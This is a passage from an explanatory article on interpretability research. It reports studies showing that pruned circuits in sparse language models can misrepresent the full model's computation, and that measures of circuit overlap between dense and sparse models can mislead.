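| 1,024 | 1 in 64 | 0.5 million |
| 3,072 | 1 in 200 | 1.3 million |
| 4,096 | 1 in 500 | 0.9 million |

The main finding mostly held up. At equal loss, the sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks about pronouns. On a third task, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked readable, and Drori then checked in four ways whether they show what the full model does.

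After "when rita went to the woods," the correct next word is "she". Drori instead set the target to "when" after female names and "is" after male ones, a pattern no model had learned. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, equivalent to a probability of about 95% on the target word. The nonsense task took more nodes than the real one, which needed about 10, but a method that only revealed existing mechanisms should not have found a circuit for it at all.

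In the full model, an attention head attends from the end of the sentence to the name. In one pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because its remaining value nodes fire strongly only on names, so the other tokens contribute almost nothing. The circuit therefore doesn't show that the head attends selectively to the name in the full model.

For two nodes, a description based on the pruned circuit would be wrong for the full model. One is negative on female names in the pruned circuit but positive on male names in the full model. The other separates questions from statements in the pruned circuit, but its activation at the end of a sentence doesn't distinguish them in the full model.

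*Different behaviour on new sentences.* The last test used sentences with two names, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned only on sentences where the names had opposite genders, and two rules work equally well on these:

| First name, second name | Match the first name | Take the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|
| Leo, Mia | him | him |
| Mia, Leo | her | her |
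| Leo, Jose | him | her |
| Mia, Rita | her | him |

The full model got 81% of same-gender sentences right, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Drori pruned the model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 of the resulting circuits reached a low enough loss. Many of those 77 gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences, as the second rule would.

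Drori sets removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but now thinks that averages might have been more faithful. The simple pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues also have evidence that at least one of their circuits reflects the full model, since they used their account of how it counts brackets to correctly predict the unpruned model's mistakes.

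According to Drori, the results show only that the pruning method is flawed and provide little evidence about whether training with sparse weights is a good idea. The results also don't undermine the predicates of Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, who removed one weight at a time and left the rest of the model running. The OthelloGPT study likewise replaced neurons with their rules without switching off all the others.

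### Why switching off many nodes can mislead

Suppose six nodes add 4, 3, −3, −2, 0.2 and −0.2 to a model's preference for "him" over "her", for a total of 2. Circuit A keeps only the first and fourth nodes, and circuit B keeps the four large ones.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes kept | 4, −2 | 4, 3, −3, −2 |
| Total with all other nodes off | 2 | 2 |
| Lowest total with some other nodes on | −1.2 | 1.8 |
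| Highest total with some other nodes on | 5.2 | 2.2 |

Both circuits match the full model, and the remaining nodes in each case add up to zero, so each circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. But circuit A leaves out two nodes with large effects that happen to cancel. They may cancel only on the prompts the researchers used for pruning.

This can happen in many more ways in a real model. Twenty nodes have over a million subsets, and a search through thousands of nodes can find a set whose effects add up to almost any answer, including a nonsensical one.

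Normalisation also makes it easier for a small circuit to produce the right answer. Before the final matrix, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size, so what matters is the share of the stream that points towards the answer. If the stream has a length of 10 and a component of 1 towards the right answer, that share is a tenth. A circuit that writes only 0.5 towards the answer in a stream of length 1 raises it to half. When Drori fixed the scaling at the full model's values, circuits became much larger. On same-gender sentences, the circuits from one sparse model then behaved more like the full model they came from, but those from another behaved less like theirs, so fixing the scaling doesn't solve the problem.

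A commenter on Drori's post, who had seen similar results with parameter decomposition, suggests a stricter test. Researchers would switch off random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or search for the subset that does the most damage, instead of switching off all of them. Circuit A would fail, because leaving on the node worth −3 changes the answer. An unrestricted search could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise in a single prompt, so the commenter's group requires a single subset for a whole batch of prompts.

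Bushnaq and colleagues pruned with and without such a search, on prompts like "The princess lost her crown". Without it, the circuits had far fewer components and often looked readable. But they also often did much better on the task than the model, with accuracy close to 100%, which suggests that they weren't reproducing the model's computation. Bushnaq and colleagues expect a large share of earlier circuit studies to have the same fault.

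The commenter suspects that recent circuits made of neurons have this problem too, but hasn't checked. They may have less of it, because Arora and colleagues rank neurons by their estimated effects instead of searching for a set that gives a low loss, which leaves fewer chances to pick a combination that scores well by chance, and because they test on new sentences. Drori expects attribution graphs, which researchers build in a similar way, to be more faithful for the first of these reasons, but says someone should check. High faithfulness and low completeness can't settle the matter, as circuit A shows. A better test would be to leave random subsets of Llama's other neurons on and check whether the 200 still determine the verb.

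### Do two models share a circuit?

If a sparse model used the same circuits as a dense one, descriptions from the first might apply to the second. Sheng and Fu compared a dense model with one in which 75% of the weights are zero, both trained to predict the next step of simple proofs. They listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in each model's circuit, then measured the overlap by dividing the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists that share eight heads score 8/12, or 0.67.

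The average overlap was 0.666, but most of it came from how the program broke ties, so it is weak evidence that the models use mostly the same heads. Many heads had equal scores, and the program ranked these in the order it listed them, which was the same for both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, even though the circuits and scores hadn't changed.

Other comparisons of the two models also found little in common. For groups of connections, the overlap was 0.163, against 0.155 expected by chance. In an analysis that scored individual weights, the models' top tens shared no weights. The top-ranked weights did matter, since removing them usually did more harm than removing random ones.

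High overlap between circuits can be equally uninformative. Extracting circuits twice from the same sparse model gave an overlap of about 0.8, but random selections of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77. Sheng and Fu recommend that studies report the random baseline, the rule for ties, and how they extracted and compared the circuits.

Two models may work similarly despite low overlap, because the heads in a layer have no natural order and different heads can do the same job. In one pair of circuits that Sheng and Fu examined closely, the dense and sparse models followed a similar sequence of steps with different components. A description of a step could then apply to both models, even though a description of a particular neuron or weight would apply only to the model it came from.
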